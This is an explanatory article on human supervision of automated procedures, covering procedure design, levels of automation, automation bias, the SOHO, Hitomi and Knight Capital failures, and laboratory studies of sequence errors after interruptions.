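# Human Supervision of Automated Multi-Step Procedures and the Errors That Arise from the Procedure

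## What supervising an automated procedure involves

A procedure is a written or coded set of steps, with their order and conditions, for reaching a stated result. Reactor crews use procedures to start turbines, pilots use them to configure an airliner for landing, and software engineers use them to change live databases. Traditionally a person read each step and then carried it out. Now a machine often carries out the steps while a person supervises. The executor is the person, conventional program or AI agent that carries out the steps. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and takes a series of actions with software tools. The supervisor is the person who watches the executor, approves its steps, or interrupts or corrects it when needed.

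Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have argued since the early 1980s that supervising an automated procedure is often harder than performing it oneself, even though it looks easier. The reasons depend on what the procedure contains and how much of it the person has handed over.

### The parts of a procedure

Nuclear plants have some of the most carefully specified procedures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) describes their parts for staff who review control room designs. Each step consists of a verb and an object. In an action step, the reader does something, and in a decision step, the reader evaluates a condition and chooses among listed actions. Some steps apply when the reader reaches them, while others apply continuously or at a certain time or instrument reading. Plant conditions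 may require operators to move to another part of the procedure or to a different procedure. A procedure also has a revision number, and it should state each precondition (what must be true before anyone takes the step) where the reader will see it before acting.

A small example from software shows how these parts fit together. An online shop needs to change the structure of the database that holds its orders, and its engineers have written an automated procedure for the job:

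1. Silence the alerts that would call out an engineer when the database behaves oddly.
2. Stop writes, so that nobody can add or change a record.
3. Back up the database.
4. Test the backup by loading it on a spare machine.
5. Alter the tables.
6. Check the data.
7. Allow writes.
8. Restore the alerts.

Steps 3 and 5 have preconditions. The copy in step 3 is complete only if writes have stopped, and nobody should alter the tables in step 5 without a working backup. Steps 4 and 6 lead to branches. If the backup will not load in step 4, the executor makes another; if the check in step 6 finds damaged records, it restores the old data. Step 5 is the irreversible step, meaning one that is impossible or very hard to undo. The backup can still reverse it until step 7 lets customers order again. After that, restoring the backup discards their new orders, and more are lost the longer the executor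 waits.

A sensible author would therefore put a hold point before step 5, where execution stops until a person releases it. Hold points are familiar from industrial inspection. An NRC regulation on the storage of spent reactor fuel provides for mandatory hold points, beyond which work should not proceed without the consent of a designated representative. It also requires that the inspectors be different people from those who did the work. This separation matters for the database too. An engineer who releases step 5 after reading only the executor's report that the backup passed has checked very little. Opening the backup is an independent check, because it does not rely on the executor's work or report.

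Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, a NASA report based on cockpit observations and interviews at airlines, list six things a procedure should specify: what the task is, when to do it, who does it, how, in what sequence, and what feedback the person gets. The eight steps above only partly meet that standard, because they give the tasks and the order but do not name the person who releases the hold point or describe the signal that confirms writes have stopped. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, includes feedback in its approach to automated procedures in process plants. Each task consists of a command that triggers it, the action itself, and a verification that the action succeeded. People and machines can share these parts, so a person may verify what a machine did, or vice versa.

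Real automated procedures also run longer than eight steps. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes the automated procedure that Nordic nuclear plants use to run their turbines up and down. A typical version has around 6 sequences, 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 sub-steps, with preconditions and end conditions.

### How the database change can go wrong

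If the executor skips step 4, the tables still change, the data check passes and the shop reopens. Nobody finds out that the backup will not load until someone needs it. A skipped step 8 is even harder to notice, because the shop then runs with its alerts off, so an unrelated fault can later cause damage without anyone being warned.

Or suppose the executor takes all eight steps but makes the backup before it stops writes. Orders that arrive between the backup and the stop exist only in the live database. If step 5 damages the tables and the engineers restore the backup, they lose those orders. The log would show eight completed steps, so a supervisor who only counted them would not notice the error.

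Repeating a step can be harmless, as with silencing the alerts twice, or it can do serious damage. If the alteration converts prices from pounds to pence, running it twice makes every price in the shop a hundred times too high. Skipped, repeated and out-of-order steps are all sequence errors. A wrong branch is a different error, in which the executor reaches a decision and takes the path meant for other conditions, such as going on to step 5 when the backup test has failed.

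A changed-instruction error is a failure caused by revising a procedure. If the shop has moved its customers' addresses to a second database, the revised step 3 backs up both databases, but an executor still running last year's version backs up only one. The error can also occur when everyone uses the new version but it is faulty or poorly understood, as happened before controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998. Automation adds another way for these errors to occur, because someone has to revise the code as well as the document. Fernandes and colleagues report that operators of the Nordic turbine system cited the difficulty of updating the automation to match changes in the plant's operating procedures.

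Finally, the executor may follow the text exactly, but the text may be wrong. If step 6 only counts the records, a change that scrambles every customer's name will pass, however closely the executor follows the step.

"Procedure-based error" is a working term here for all of these, not an established category. It means a failure in the steps, their order, their version or their fit to the situation. Accident statistics have usually used other categories. Degani and Wiener reproduce a 1987 analysis of 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984 in which airlines lost a jet. The most common crew factor, at 33%, was "pilot deviation from basic operational procedures". A count of deviations alone doesn't show whether the pilot was careless or the procedure was bad. Degani and Wiener found the label somewhat misleading and argued that one should first ask whether the procedure suited the conditions in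 which pilots had to use it, and whether something in its design or teaching led a responsible pilot to depart from it.

The term "procedure-based error" does not cover equipment failures or a supervisor's failure to notice an error. If the disk that holds the backup breaks during step 3, that is an equipment failure. If the test then shows an unreadable copy and the executor alters the tables anyway, that is a procedure-based error. If the engineer at the hold point releases step 5 without looking at the test result, that is a separate failure to notice, in addition to the executor's error. All three can easily happen in one night, but they need different remedies. A sturdier disk does not stop the executor from taking a wrong branch, and a program that refuses to start step 5 without a passed test does not make the engineer more attentive.

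### From doing the steps to approving them

The usual reason for keeping a person in the system is that nobody can write a procedure for everything. Degani and Wiener give the example of the DC-10 that lost all its hydraulic systems, and with them normal control of the aircraft, before crash-landing at Sioux City. When the captain asked for the procedure, the flight engineer answered, "There is none." The crew improvised, and well over half the passengers survived.

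Following a procedure on paper takes a good deal of thought. The reader compares instrument readings with the values in the text, judges whether a caution applies, remembers the path taken so far, and keeps the continuously applicable steps in mind. A computer-based procedure takes over some of this work. It appears on a screen, tracks progress and may evaluate conditions, but people usually still carry out the actions. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) describes the three types that an engineering standard, IEEE 1786, distinguishes. Type 1 displays the text, with links for moving around in it. Type 2 adds live plant data and works out whether the conditions in a step hold. Type 3 can also send commands to equipment, so the screen serves as a control panel. This is close to procedure-based automation, in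 which the system itself carries out the steps.

Operators using paper procedures call out the procedure's status and the actions it requires to one another, so a second person hears each one and can check it. Gertman and colleagues point out that when each operator can read this information on a screen, the exchange may break down, and the second check may be lost.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the database change, one program might count the writes per second, work out from the count whether writes have stopped, choose whether to go on or wait, and run the command that alters the tables. Another might only count the writes and work out whether they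 have stopped. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's influential 1978 scale had ten points on a single line, so it could not describe a system that does all the analysis but takes no action.

The NRC uses five levels to describe who may act. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues adapted them from an earlier scheme by the aviation researcher Charles Billings (*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, 2010).

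- In manual operation, people do everything.
- In shared operation, the automation performs some tasks and people perform the others.
- In operation by consent, the automation acts when operators direct it to, and they monitor it closely and approve its actions.
- In operation by exception, it runs essentially on its own unless it meets particular circumstances, in which case operators must approve critical decisions.
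- In autonomous operation, people monitor and act as a backup where that is necessary, feasible and permitted. Normally they cannot disable the system.

The NRC guidelines use reactor start-up to distinguish consent from exception. Under consent, the automation completes one sequence and stops so that an operator can verify the result and authorize the next. Under exception, which is one level higher, the automation verifies its own work and proceeds to the next sequence without waiting for authorization, stopping only if something unexpected happens.

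A crew can change the level of automation. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerized procedure that normally runs a block of steps and then waits for the operator, but operators can switch it to shared operation if they want to control each transition themselves. Some designs change the level automatically, for instance when the system detects that the operator is overloaded. This saves the operator the effort of switching, but the operator may not realise the level has changed.

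### Where the system gains authority to act

Choi and Kim (2026) present the most detailed scale specifically for procedures in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*. In these compact reactors, a few people look after many units. One American design, NuScale's, is approved for three operators to control up to twelve units. The scale's six levels roughly match the NRC's, and the database change would run quite differently under each.

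| Choi and Kim's level | Nearest NRC level | The database change at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digitized paper procedure | Manual | The engineer reads the eight steps on a screen, makes every judgement and types every command. |
| 2. Cognitive-aiding procedure | Manual to shared | The screen highlights the current step, ticks off finished ones and shows live figures. The engineer judges and acts. |
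| 3. Decision-aiding procedure | Shared | The system evaluates preconditions, recommends a branch and warns of inconsistent input. The engineer still types every command. |
| 4. Procedure-based automation, consent | Operation by consent | The system runs a block of steps after the engineer presses "Execute". |
| 5. Procedure-based automation, exception | Operation by exception | The system announces the next block and runs it unless the engineer rejects it within a set time. |
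| 6. Autonomous procedure execution | Autonomous | The system selects, starts, runs and ends the procedure. The engineer watches and may intervene. |

Choi and Kim place the turning point between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3 the system may display, evaluate and recommend, but only a person can change anything in the plant. At Level 4 the system first has authority to act, and the operator changes from controller to approver. Operating equipment from within the procedure, one of the 22 functions they list for computerized procedures, is absent below Level 4. The idea of a single decisive transition comes from scales for self-driving cars, where it marks the point at which the system, rather than the driver, has to cope when something fails. The transition matters to designers and regulators because Choi and Kim call for more thorough testing of how people work with the system from Level 4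 up, where the automation may increase the operator's workload by adding the tasks of monitoring it and taking over from it.

Choi and Kim's scheme is a design proposal, and they leave simulator trials of it to future work. They acknowledge that they identify only one turning point, and there is a decent case for another between Levels 4 and 5. At Level 4, nothing runs without the engineer's consent, so the database change stops if the engineer stops paying attention. At Level 5 the change continues, so inattention can lead to data loss rather than just delay. Choi and Kim favour lower levels for emergency procedures, citing a simulator study, and see more use for higher levels in routine operation, where long monitoring wears down attention.

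The literature uses "by exception" in different senses. Here it has the meaning of Choi and Kim's Level 5, in which the system acts unless the supervisor notices a problem and objects before the time runs out. That arrangement would fail if the supervisor stepped away during that time. In the NRC's start-up example, the automation has to recognise that something is out of the ordinary, so a weak data check at step 6 would let a problem pass without anyone being told.

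Researchers dispute how well any such scale predicts what operators do. Replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should turn from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The levels are probably safest as a vocabulary for describing who holds which authority. A conventional program runs the steps its programmers coded, but an AI agent may choose, reorder or drop steps as it goes. An agent's level of automation therefore specifies what it may do without asking, but not whether it will keep to the procedure.

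### What happens to the person who watches

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes the classic argument that supervision is hard. It argues that automation may expand the problems with human operators that it was meant to eliminate. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and someone who has only been watching has a poor grasp of the current state of the process. They also need to be more skilled than usual when they take over, because the process is misbehaving. Monitoring is also hard because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A person also has "an impossible task" if they must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better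 than people do.

Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, use "irony" for a solution that increases the problem it should reduce, and apply the word to training and procedures as well as to automation. This could happen with the database if the team added another hold point after each mishap, until there were so many that the engineer released them by reflex. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of how far technology had resolved Bainbridge's problems, found that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable. It added a new one from cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead to less dependable systems because developers bypass their company's procedures.

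The out-of-the-loop problem, a term that recurs throughout the research, is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a process they no longer perform. An engineer who has approved two hundred database changes may have forgotten how to restore a backup by hand, and may not know whether writes are on or off if the run stops halfway. The Nordic turbine operators studied by Fernandes and colleagues reported similar difficulty understanding what to do when the automatic sequence was interrupted. The study involved 19 people in five control rooms, so it shows that operators experience the problem but not how often it leads to a mistake.

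Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without adequate checking. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 survey of how people use automation, treated such over-reliance as a form of misuse that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Automation bias and loss of skill can occur separately. An engineer who restored a backup by hand last week, and is able to judge one, may still see "test passed" and release the hold point without checking the backup. A colleague who opens every backup may no longer be able to tell a good one from a bad one. More practice would help the colleague but might do little for the engineer.

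Reliable automation can make supervision harder. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

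## What accident investigations show

Bainbridge's worry about systems that have worked well for a long time applies to the SOHO solar observatory, a joint mission of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA). Controllers lost contact with it on 25 June 1998, just after completing two years of very successful observations. The agencies' joint investigation board found no fault on board the spacecraft and concluded that the errors were all made on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

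### SOHO: a new function under an old name

SOHO carried three gyroscopes to measure roll, its rotation around the axis that points at the Sun. Gyro A measured roll for the safe mode, an emergency mode that keeps the spacecraft facing the Sun until controllers restore normal operation. Gyro B detected excessive roll, which would trigger the safe mode. Gyro C measured roll for the main control computer.

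Gyroscopes wear out, so in late 1996 the SOHO mission decided to run them less. The flight operations team controlled them with stored sequences of commands. One of these, IRU-REST, stopped the gyros and then switched on a software function that would restart Gyro A if the spacecraft entered safe mode. Another, A_CONFIG_N, only prepared the gyros for the next manoeuvre after a calibration. In February 1997 someone on the team added an option to A_CONFIG_N to stop Gyro A as well, but left out the command that switches the restart function back on.

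The sequence kept its name, as if the online shop's step 3 had begun to turn off the alerts as well but was still called "back up the database". The change request was an internal document, and nobody at NASA, ESA or Matra Marconi Space, the spacecraft's lead builder, knew about the change. Yet in emails about two related sequences, the company's resident engineer had told the team that the restart function must be on whenever Gyro A stops.

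The new version entered service in March 1997 and did no harm for almost 16 months. The team calibrated the gyros in April and September 1997, but both times it stopped them with IRU-REST and did not use the new option. It first used the option on 24 June 1998, after an antenna scheduling problem had forced the calibration and the manoeuvre that follows it into a single day. The two were then so close together that no gyro needed to be stopped, but the rewritten script for the day called for it anyway. The danger began with this first use, so the revision date gave little indication of it, and a supervisor who relied on the sequence's trouble-free record of more than a year would have been badly misled.

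Even then nothing visible happened, because the missing command mattered only if SOHO entered safe mode. It did so that evening:

1. At 7:16 p.m. Gyro B, which a second faulty sequence had left on the wrong setting, indicated a roll rate 20 times too high. SOHO entered safe mode, and Gyro A did not restart.
2. The team corrected Gyro B's setting and began the recovery without noticing that Gyro A was still. The control computer, now relying on Gyro A, corrected for a drift that a stopped gyro does not have. It fired thrusters against a roll that did not exist and so created a real one. Gyro B detected it, and at 10:35 p.m. SOHO entered safe mode again.
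3. Gyro A now indicated no roll while Gyro B indicated some. The team quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off, which removed the automatic protection against fast roll.
4. The team started the recovery again, and the thrusters spun the spacecraft faster until it could no longer keep pointing at the Sun. Contact ended at 12:43 a.m.

The first omission was in the text of the procedure, A_CONFIG_N. The executor ran every command it contained. The operators later skipped steps during recovery. NASA/ESA found that they did not confirm that Gyro A was spinning or examine three frames of data that SOHO had stored just before the emergency, although their recovery script called for both. Nobody convened the formal review board that standard practice required before declaring a key component dead. The safe mode gave the operators at least 48 hours to think, but they began each recovery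 almost at once.

The changed instruction was hard to see because the day's script listed sequences by name, so anyone skimming it would have seen a familiar name. Limited competence contributed to two errors. The person who altered A_CONFIG_N did not know the spacecraft well enough to see what the missing command did, and the team later misread the gyros. The team relied on two representatives of ESA and the manufacturer for deeper knowledge, but neither knew the language of the command sequences, so the people who best understood the spacecraft could not properly check the procedure.

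NASA/ESA concluded that checking whether Gyro A was spinning, at any time in those five hours, would have prevented the loss. It would have been better to catch the error in early 1997, by having the new sequence's author and an engineer who knew the spacecraft read the sequence line by line. The team tested its changes on a simulator instead, and according to the board's diagram of causes, the simulator could not find this error. According to the NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue*, a later retelling, the team also simulated each change separately and never all of them together. Controllers regained contact in August, and SOHO was fully working again by late September.

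### Hitomi: a task that no procedure covered

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, broke apart in orbit on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. According to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from JAXA, the space agency that ran the mission, numbers that an operator had typed in a month earlier were part of the cause.

On 28 February the satellite extended a boom with instruments at its tip. This changed the distribution of its mass, so its thrusters needed new control settings. Three days earlier, JAXA and its support contractor had decided to base those settings on how the thrusters were performing in orbit. The written plans did not include this task, although the mission's planners had held more than 60 coordination meetings in the months before launch.

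The calculation needed two programs. The first produced a table of 24 numbers, six negative, and the operator had to make the negative ones positive and enter all 24 into the second program by hand. The operator had used both programs before but had never done this job, and did not know the signs had to be changed. Engineers had built the programs for their own use during development, so there was no manual and no training. With the wrong signs, a request to turn the satellite one way could fire thrusters that turned it the other way.

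A simulator run should have followed. On a busy day, one of the contractor's operators verbally asked another to do it but did not make clear that the thruster settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA did not notice the omission and ordered the upload.

The settings went unused for four weeks because Hitomi normally controlled its attitude with spinning wheels. On 26 March a separate problem brought them into use. After a turn towards a new target, the control software wrongly estimated that the satellite was rotating by about 22 degrees an hour and set it rotating to cancel this. The star tracker's readings differed from the estimate, but the designers had configured the software to use its own estimate whenever the two differed by more than one degree. They had also chosen not to use the sun sensor to detect such a fault. When the wheels reached their limit, the satellite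 switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. The thrusters accelerated the spin until the solar panels broke off. JAXA had no data from the final minutes and reconstructed the events by simulation.

Design choices, not the typing error, therefore started the accident, and thrusters with correct settings should have ended it by turning the panels back to the Sun. Whether the missing sign conversion counts as a skipped step is debatable, because no written procedure contained it. The skipped simulator run is a clearer omission. The changed instruction was a new task that arrived at three days' notice, and the gap in competence was a single fact that an otherwise experienced operator had never learned.

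A simulator run could also have saved Hitomi. When JAXA later simulated the satellite with the same settings, the spin accelerated as it must have done in orbit, so a run in February would probably have exposed the error. But there was no hold point, and neither JAXA nor the contractor had defined how anyone would confirm the result before going on. JAXA has since decided that, as a rule, operators should use settings verified before launch, and that any others must pass a simulator test first.

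### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital traded out of control for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. It still contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the code without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself.

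In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the order router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, those seven handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

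From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Once the trouble began, the engineers tried to fix it while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders now started it there too.

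The technician made a sequence error by missing one repetition of a step otherwise done properly. This led to a changed-instruction error because the eighth server was then running a different version from the others, and the same flag had a different meaning there. Competence is harder to judge, because the SEC faulted Knight's procedures more than anyone's skill, and going back to the last version that worked is a common remedy for a bad release. The engineers lacked guidance on handling an incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

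The SEC said "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have averted the losses. Knight did not require a second technician to review the router's deployments, although other groups in the firm had written deployment procedures. The double-check would have had to be independent and cover all eight servers. The SEC also criticised the lack of any control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have limited the damage whatever the cause. It seems to me the more valuable of the two, since nobody can list in advance every way a deployment might go wrong.

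### Hidden faults and wrong repairs

All three faults stayed hidden because normal running never used the faulty part. SOHO's went unnoticed for almost 16 months, Hitomi's for four weeks, and Knight's for seven years after the firm moved the counting function. Each uneventful day could look like evidence that the change was sound. A supervisor would have learned more by asking whether anyone had ever run that part than by asking how long the version had been in service.

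At SOHO and at Knight, the people who stepped in also disabled something that was working. The SOHO team switched off the one gyro that was correctly measuring the roll, and Knight's engineers removed the good code. Neither decision was foolish on its face, since one of two disagreeing instruments is probably wrong, and it is natural to suspect the release when trouble follows it. But both groups acted before finding out what state the system was in. Bainbridge predicted this difficulty for people who take over from automation. Two cases are too few to establish how common it is.

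### What collections of incident reports add

Most errors have much less serious consequences than the loss of a satellite. Aviation has a large archive of such errors in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up so that pilots, controllers and others could report unsafe events voluntarily. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

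Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviewed 1,091 of these reports on airline flights and analysed the 245 that described both a crew error and how someone noticed it. Lapses, in which a pilot fails to do something required, made up 41%. Mistakes, in which the pilot's intention was wrong, made up 39%. The other 20% were slips, in which the pilot intended the right thing but did it wrongly, for instance by entering 3,000 feet instead of 8,000.

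A lapse, a mistake or a slip could each produce the same visible result. Of 88 flights that strayed from their assigned altitude, 42 involved a lapse, 29 a mistake and 17 a slip. Alexander argues that outcome statistics are therefore a poor guide to remedies. Degani and Wiener made a similar argument about counts of "deviation from procedures".

Air traffic controllers caught 53% of the errors, the pilot who had made the error caught 24%, and the other pilot caught 19%. Errors that controllers notice are over-represented because pilots tend to file reports to gain immunity for violations that a controller has seen, so these figures don't show that controllers are the best safeguard.

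Crews caught 19 of 38 omissions through routine checks, such as a regular look over the aircraft's settings, but only 15 of 52 wrong actions. The difference was not statistically significant, but it makes sense because a wrong action usually changes something that a pilot may notice, whereas an omission often changes nothing, so someone has to look for it. The missing command in A_CONFIG_N was an omission of this kind, and the SOHO team skipped the routine check that would have revealed its effect.

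Inattention contributed to 89% of the lapses and 39% of the mistakes. Interruptions, for instance by a flight attendant, led to 20 lapses and no slips. Dismukes, writing about a NASA project on such errors, similarly concluded from accident reports that nearly half of the accidents investigators attributed to crew error involved interruption, distraction or preoccupation with another task. In one of them, a DC-9 landed with its wheels up. The crew had not switched the hydraulic pumps to high, which they needed to do before lowering the landing gear, and were too busy with an unstable approach to notice that the gear had stayed up.

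Automation might make errors in prioritising tasks more common. Wilson and Funk compared two samples of 210 incident reports and found such errors in 28 reports from pilots of highly automated aircraft and 15 from pilots of traditional ones, a statistically significant difference. But pilots of highly automated aircraft may be more willing to report this kind of error, and neither sample includes flights on which nothing went wrong.

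### What the reports leave out

An investigation of an accident or incident can establish that a chain of events is possible and how each link led to the next, but it cannot establish how likely the chain is, because it has no count of the successful runs. Suppose that two brokers let technicians deploy code without a second check. At one, a technician misses a server in one deployment out of ten, and at the other, in one out of ten thousand. If each broker then had an accident, the two investigation reports could be identical.

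For the same reason, three accidents with a missing check do not show how much the check helps. Most successful missions may skip it too. SOHO's history contains a hint of this. In March 1998, the team took a similar shortcut while recovering from a safe mode. The shortcut caused a second safe mode, but the team recovered without lasting harm, and NASA/ESA thought the experience had given it false confidence. In June, the same kind of deviation led to the loss of the spacecraft. Measuring the check's value would require comparing how often things go wrong with it and without it.

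Hindsight is a subtler problem. David Woods and colleagues, quoted by Alexander, define human error as performance that looks clearly substandard "when viewed in retrospect". The SOHO board was surely right that verifying Gyro A "would have precluded the mishap", but it already knew which of the spacecraft's many readings to look at. To the team that night, a reading of zero from Gyro A could also have meant a healthy gyro on a steady spacecraft.

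One partial remedy is to ask whether anyone had required the check before the accident. The criticism of the SOHO team stands up well on that test, because its own script included an instruction to confirm that Gyro A was spinning. Hitomi's simulator run was also required, though no one had defined how to confirm that it had taken place. The missing double-check at Knight is the weakest case of the three, because the firm had no rule requiring one on that system, and the SEC wrote only that it "could have" averted the events.

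The investigators' positions also matter. JAXA investigated a mission it had run itself. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013), so no court tested them.

Finally, errors that someone catches in time mostly leave no record. Alexander suggests that slips are scarce in the aviation reports because pilots correct them before they become reportable. If a colleague at Knight had spotted the eighth server in July 2012, the SEC would have issued no order, and there would probably be no document at all. The missing records make human supervision look worse than it is, including in studies that replay old aviation accidents with electronic checklists and in public lists of incidents with AI agents. Alexander's sample also contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

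## Laboratory experiments on step order, changed instructions and practice

Unlike accident reports, which leave out the runs that went well, a laboratory experiment can count every step, right or wrong. It can therefore show how often people lose their place and what makes this more likely, but getting enough errors to study is difficult. In *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had people make 50 actual cups of coffee, with interruptions, to collect enough mistakes. Even the worst-timed interruptions produced an error rate of only about 4%.

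### Losing one's place in UNRAVEL

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, used a task that produces errors much faster. Its seven steps follow the letters of the word UNRAVEL, so anyone who can spell the word knows the order. At each step the screen shows a letter and a digit, and the participant makes one choice about them. At U they report whether a character is underlined or in italics, at N whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether a character is red or yellow. They continue this way through L, then start again at U.

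Every display allows all seven choices, so participants cannot tell from it which one is due. Each of the 14 possible answers has its own key, so a keypress shows which step the participant thought they were on. A participant who answers "red" straight after the U step has skipped N, which is a sequence error. If they reach R on time but answer "red" to a yellow character, they have kept their place but got the answer wrong.

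The display vanished once every six steps on average, and the participant had to type a few characters before going on. This took 200 students an average of 4.4 seconds. They made sequence errors on 5.8% of the steps immediately after an interruption, compared with 1.8% of the next four steps. Another 100 students had less to type and needed 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task. They made sequence errors on 4.3% of the steps immediately after an interruption and 2.0% of the next four.

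Interruptions made students more likely to answer the wrong question, but no less accurate when they answered the right one. Alexander found a similar pattern in the aviation reports, where interruptions led to lapses but not to slips. The students took about 0.3 seconds longer after the 4.4-second interruptions and no longer than usual after the shorter ones, so a colleague watching them would have seen little hesitation that might signal a mistake.

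The difficulty of a step had surprisingly little effect on sequence errors. Students found N much harder than R but made sequence errors at similar rates on the two. Working hard on a step apparently doesn't make it easier to remember whether one has done it.

The percentages would be a poor forecast for any workplace, because the experimenters told students who scored above 90% to go faster and deliberately removed every cue to the current step. A computer-based procedure that ticks off finished steps restores that cue. An interruption of a few seconds doubled or tripled the error rate on the next step, and that relative increase probably carries over better to workplaces.

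### How memory selects the next step

Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, explain these errors with a mathematical model of memory. It assumes that people find the next step by first remembering the last one:

1. Each completed step leaves a trace in memory. Traces fade with time, so the newest is usually the strongest.
2. To continue, the person retrieves whichever trace is strongest at that moment and takes it for the step they have just done.
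3. That step then activates its successors in the stored sequence. The next step gets the most activation, the one after it somewhat less, and the person performs whichever is most active.
4. All these strengths fluctuate at random. Usually the right trace and the right successor win anyway, but occasionally a neighbour is briefly stronger.

When a student has just finished R, the older trace of N may be stronger than the trace of R. The student then concludes that N was the last step, looks up the step after N and does R again. If the student correctly remembers R but V is briefly more active than A, they skip A. Students rarely jump to more distant steps, because the traces of those steps are older or their activation is weaker.

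The errors of the 300 students fit this account fairly well. In both directions, errors landed one step away from the correct step significantly more often than two steps away. During uninterrupted work, the students skipped a step more often than they repeated one. After an interruption, repeating the last step became the more common error, though the difference was significant only for the longer interruptions. The model can explain this shift because new traces fade faster than old ones, so the newest trace loses some of its advantage over older ones during an interruption.

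Altmann and Trafton tested the model by blanking the screen for one second after about half of the steps. The original model implied that the pause would increase errors, since it gave the newest trace time to fade. Among 150 participants, however, errors fell by about a seventh, from an average of 0.610% without a pause to 0.525% with one, counting each distance from the correct step separately. Altmann and Trafton then assumed that attention at least partly protects the newest trace during an empty pause. That seems reasonable, but they added the assumption to fit the result, so the result is not independent evidence for the revised model. The practical benefit is small, though a one-second delay may be worthwhile where a single wrong step has very serious consequences.

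People also try to keep their place when they are interrupted. In the same experiment, where interruptions lasted about 20 seconds, 125 of the 150 participants said they had reminded themselves where they were, for instance by saying the last or next step aloud. Altmann and Trafton expect interruptions to do more harm where they are rare or surprising and people don't have such a strategy ready.

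Longer interruptions are generally more disruptive. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, lasting up to a minute. *Procedural error and task interruption* (Altmann and Hambrick, 2016), a report to the US Navy, describes an experiment with interruptions of 2.7 to 30 seconds. It concludes that where repeating a step is especially harmful, as in giving a dose of medicine, the time to prevent interruptions is immediately after that step. In the database change, this would be after step 5. An engineer working by hand who answers a message just after converting the prices from pounds to pence may convert them again.

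### Practice with the task and with interruptions

Altmann and Hambrick had 224 people perform a computer-based procedure in two sessions on separate days. According to Medical Xpress' *Skilled workers more prone to mistakes when interrupted* (2017), participants were faster and, on most measures, more accurate in the second session, but they resumed at the wrong place more often after interruptions. A possible explanation, based on the memory account, is that working faster leaves memory traces closer together in time, which makes them harder to tell apart later.

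The practised participants did better on most measures, and two sessions did not make them experts, so the finding does not show that beginners are safer. Altmann suggested that experts who work both quickly and accurately have probably found ways to keep their place. The finding is mainly evidence against the assumption that a fluent person needs no protection from interruptions.

Practice in handling interruptions has a different effect from practice in the task alone. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep task*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) gave 89 students a similar five-step procedure and interrupted them 24, 72 or 214 times, with two groups at 72. Students interrupted 24 times made sequence errors on 13.7% of the steps that followed an interruption, compared with 4% for those interrupted 214 times. Without an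 interruption, every group's sequence error rate stayed below 1%.

But the frequently interrupted students were slower when no interruption came, taking about 1.5 seconds per step, compared with about 1.0 in the group with the fewest interruptions. If frequent retrieval had simply strengthened their memory of the task, they should have become faster on these steps too. Radović and colleagues conclude that these students had changed their strategy and were preparing for interruptions all the time.

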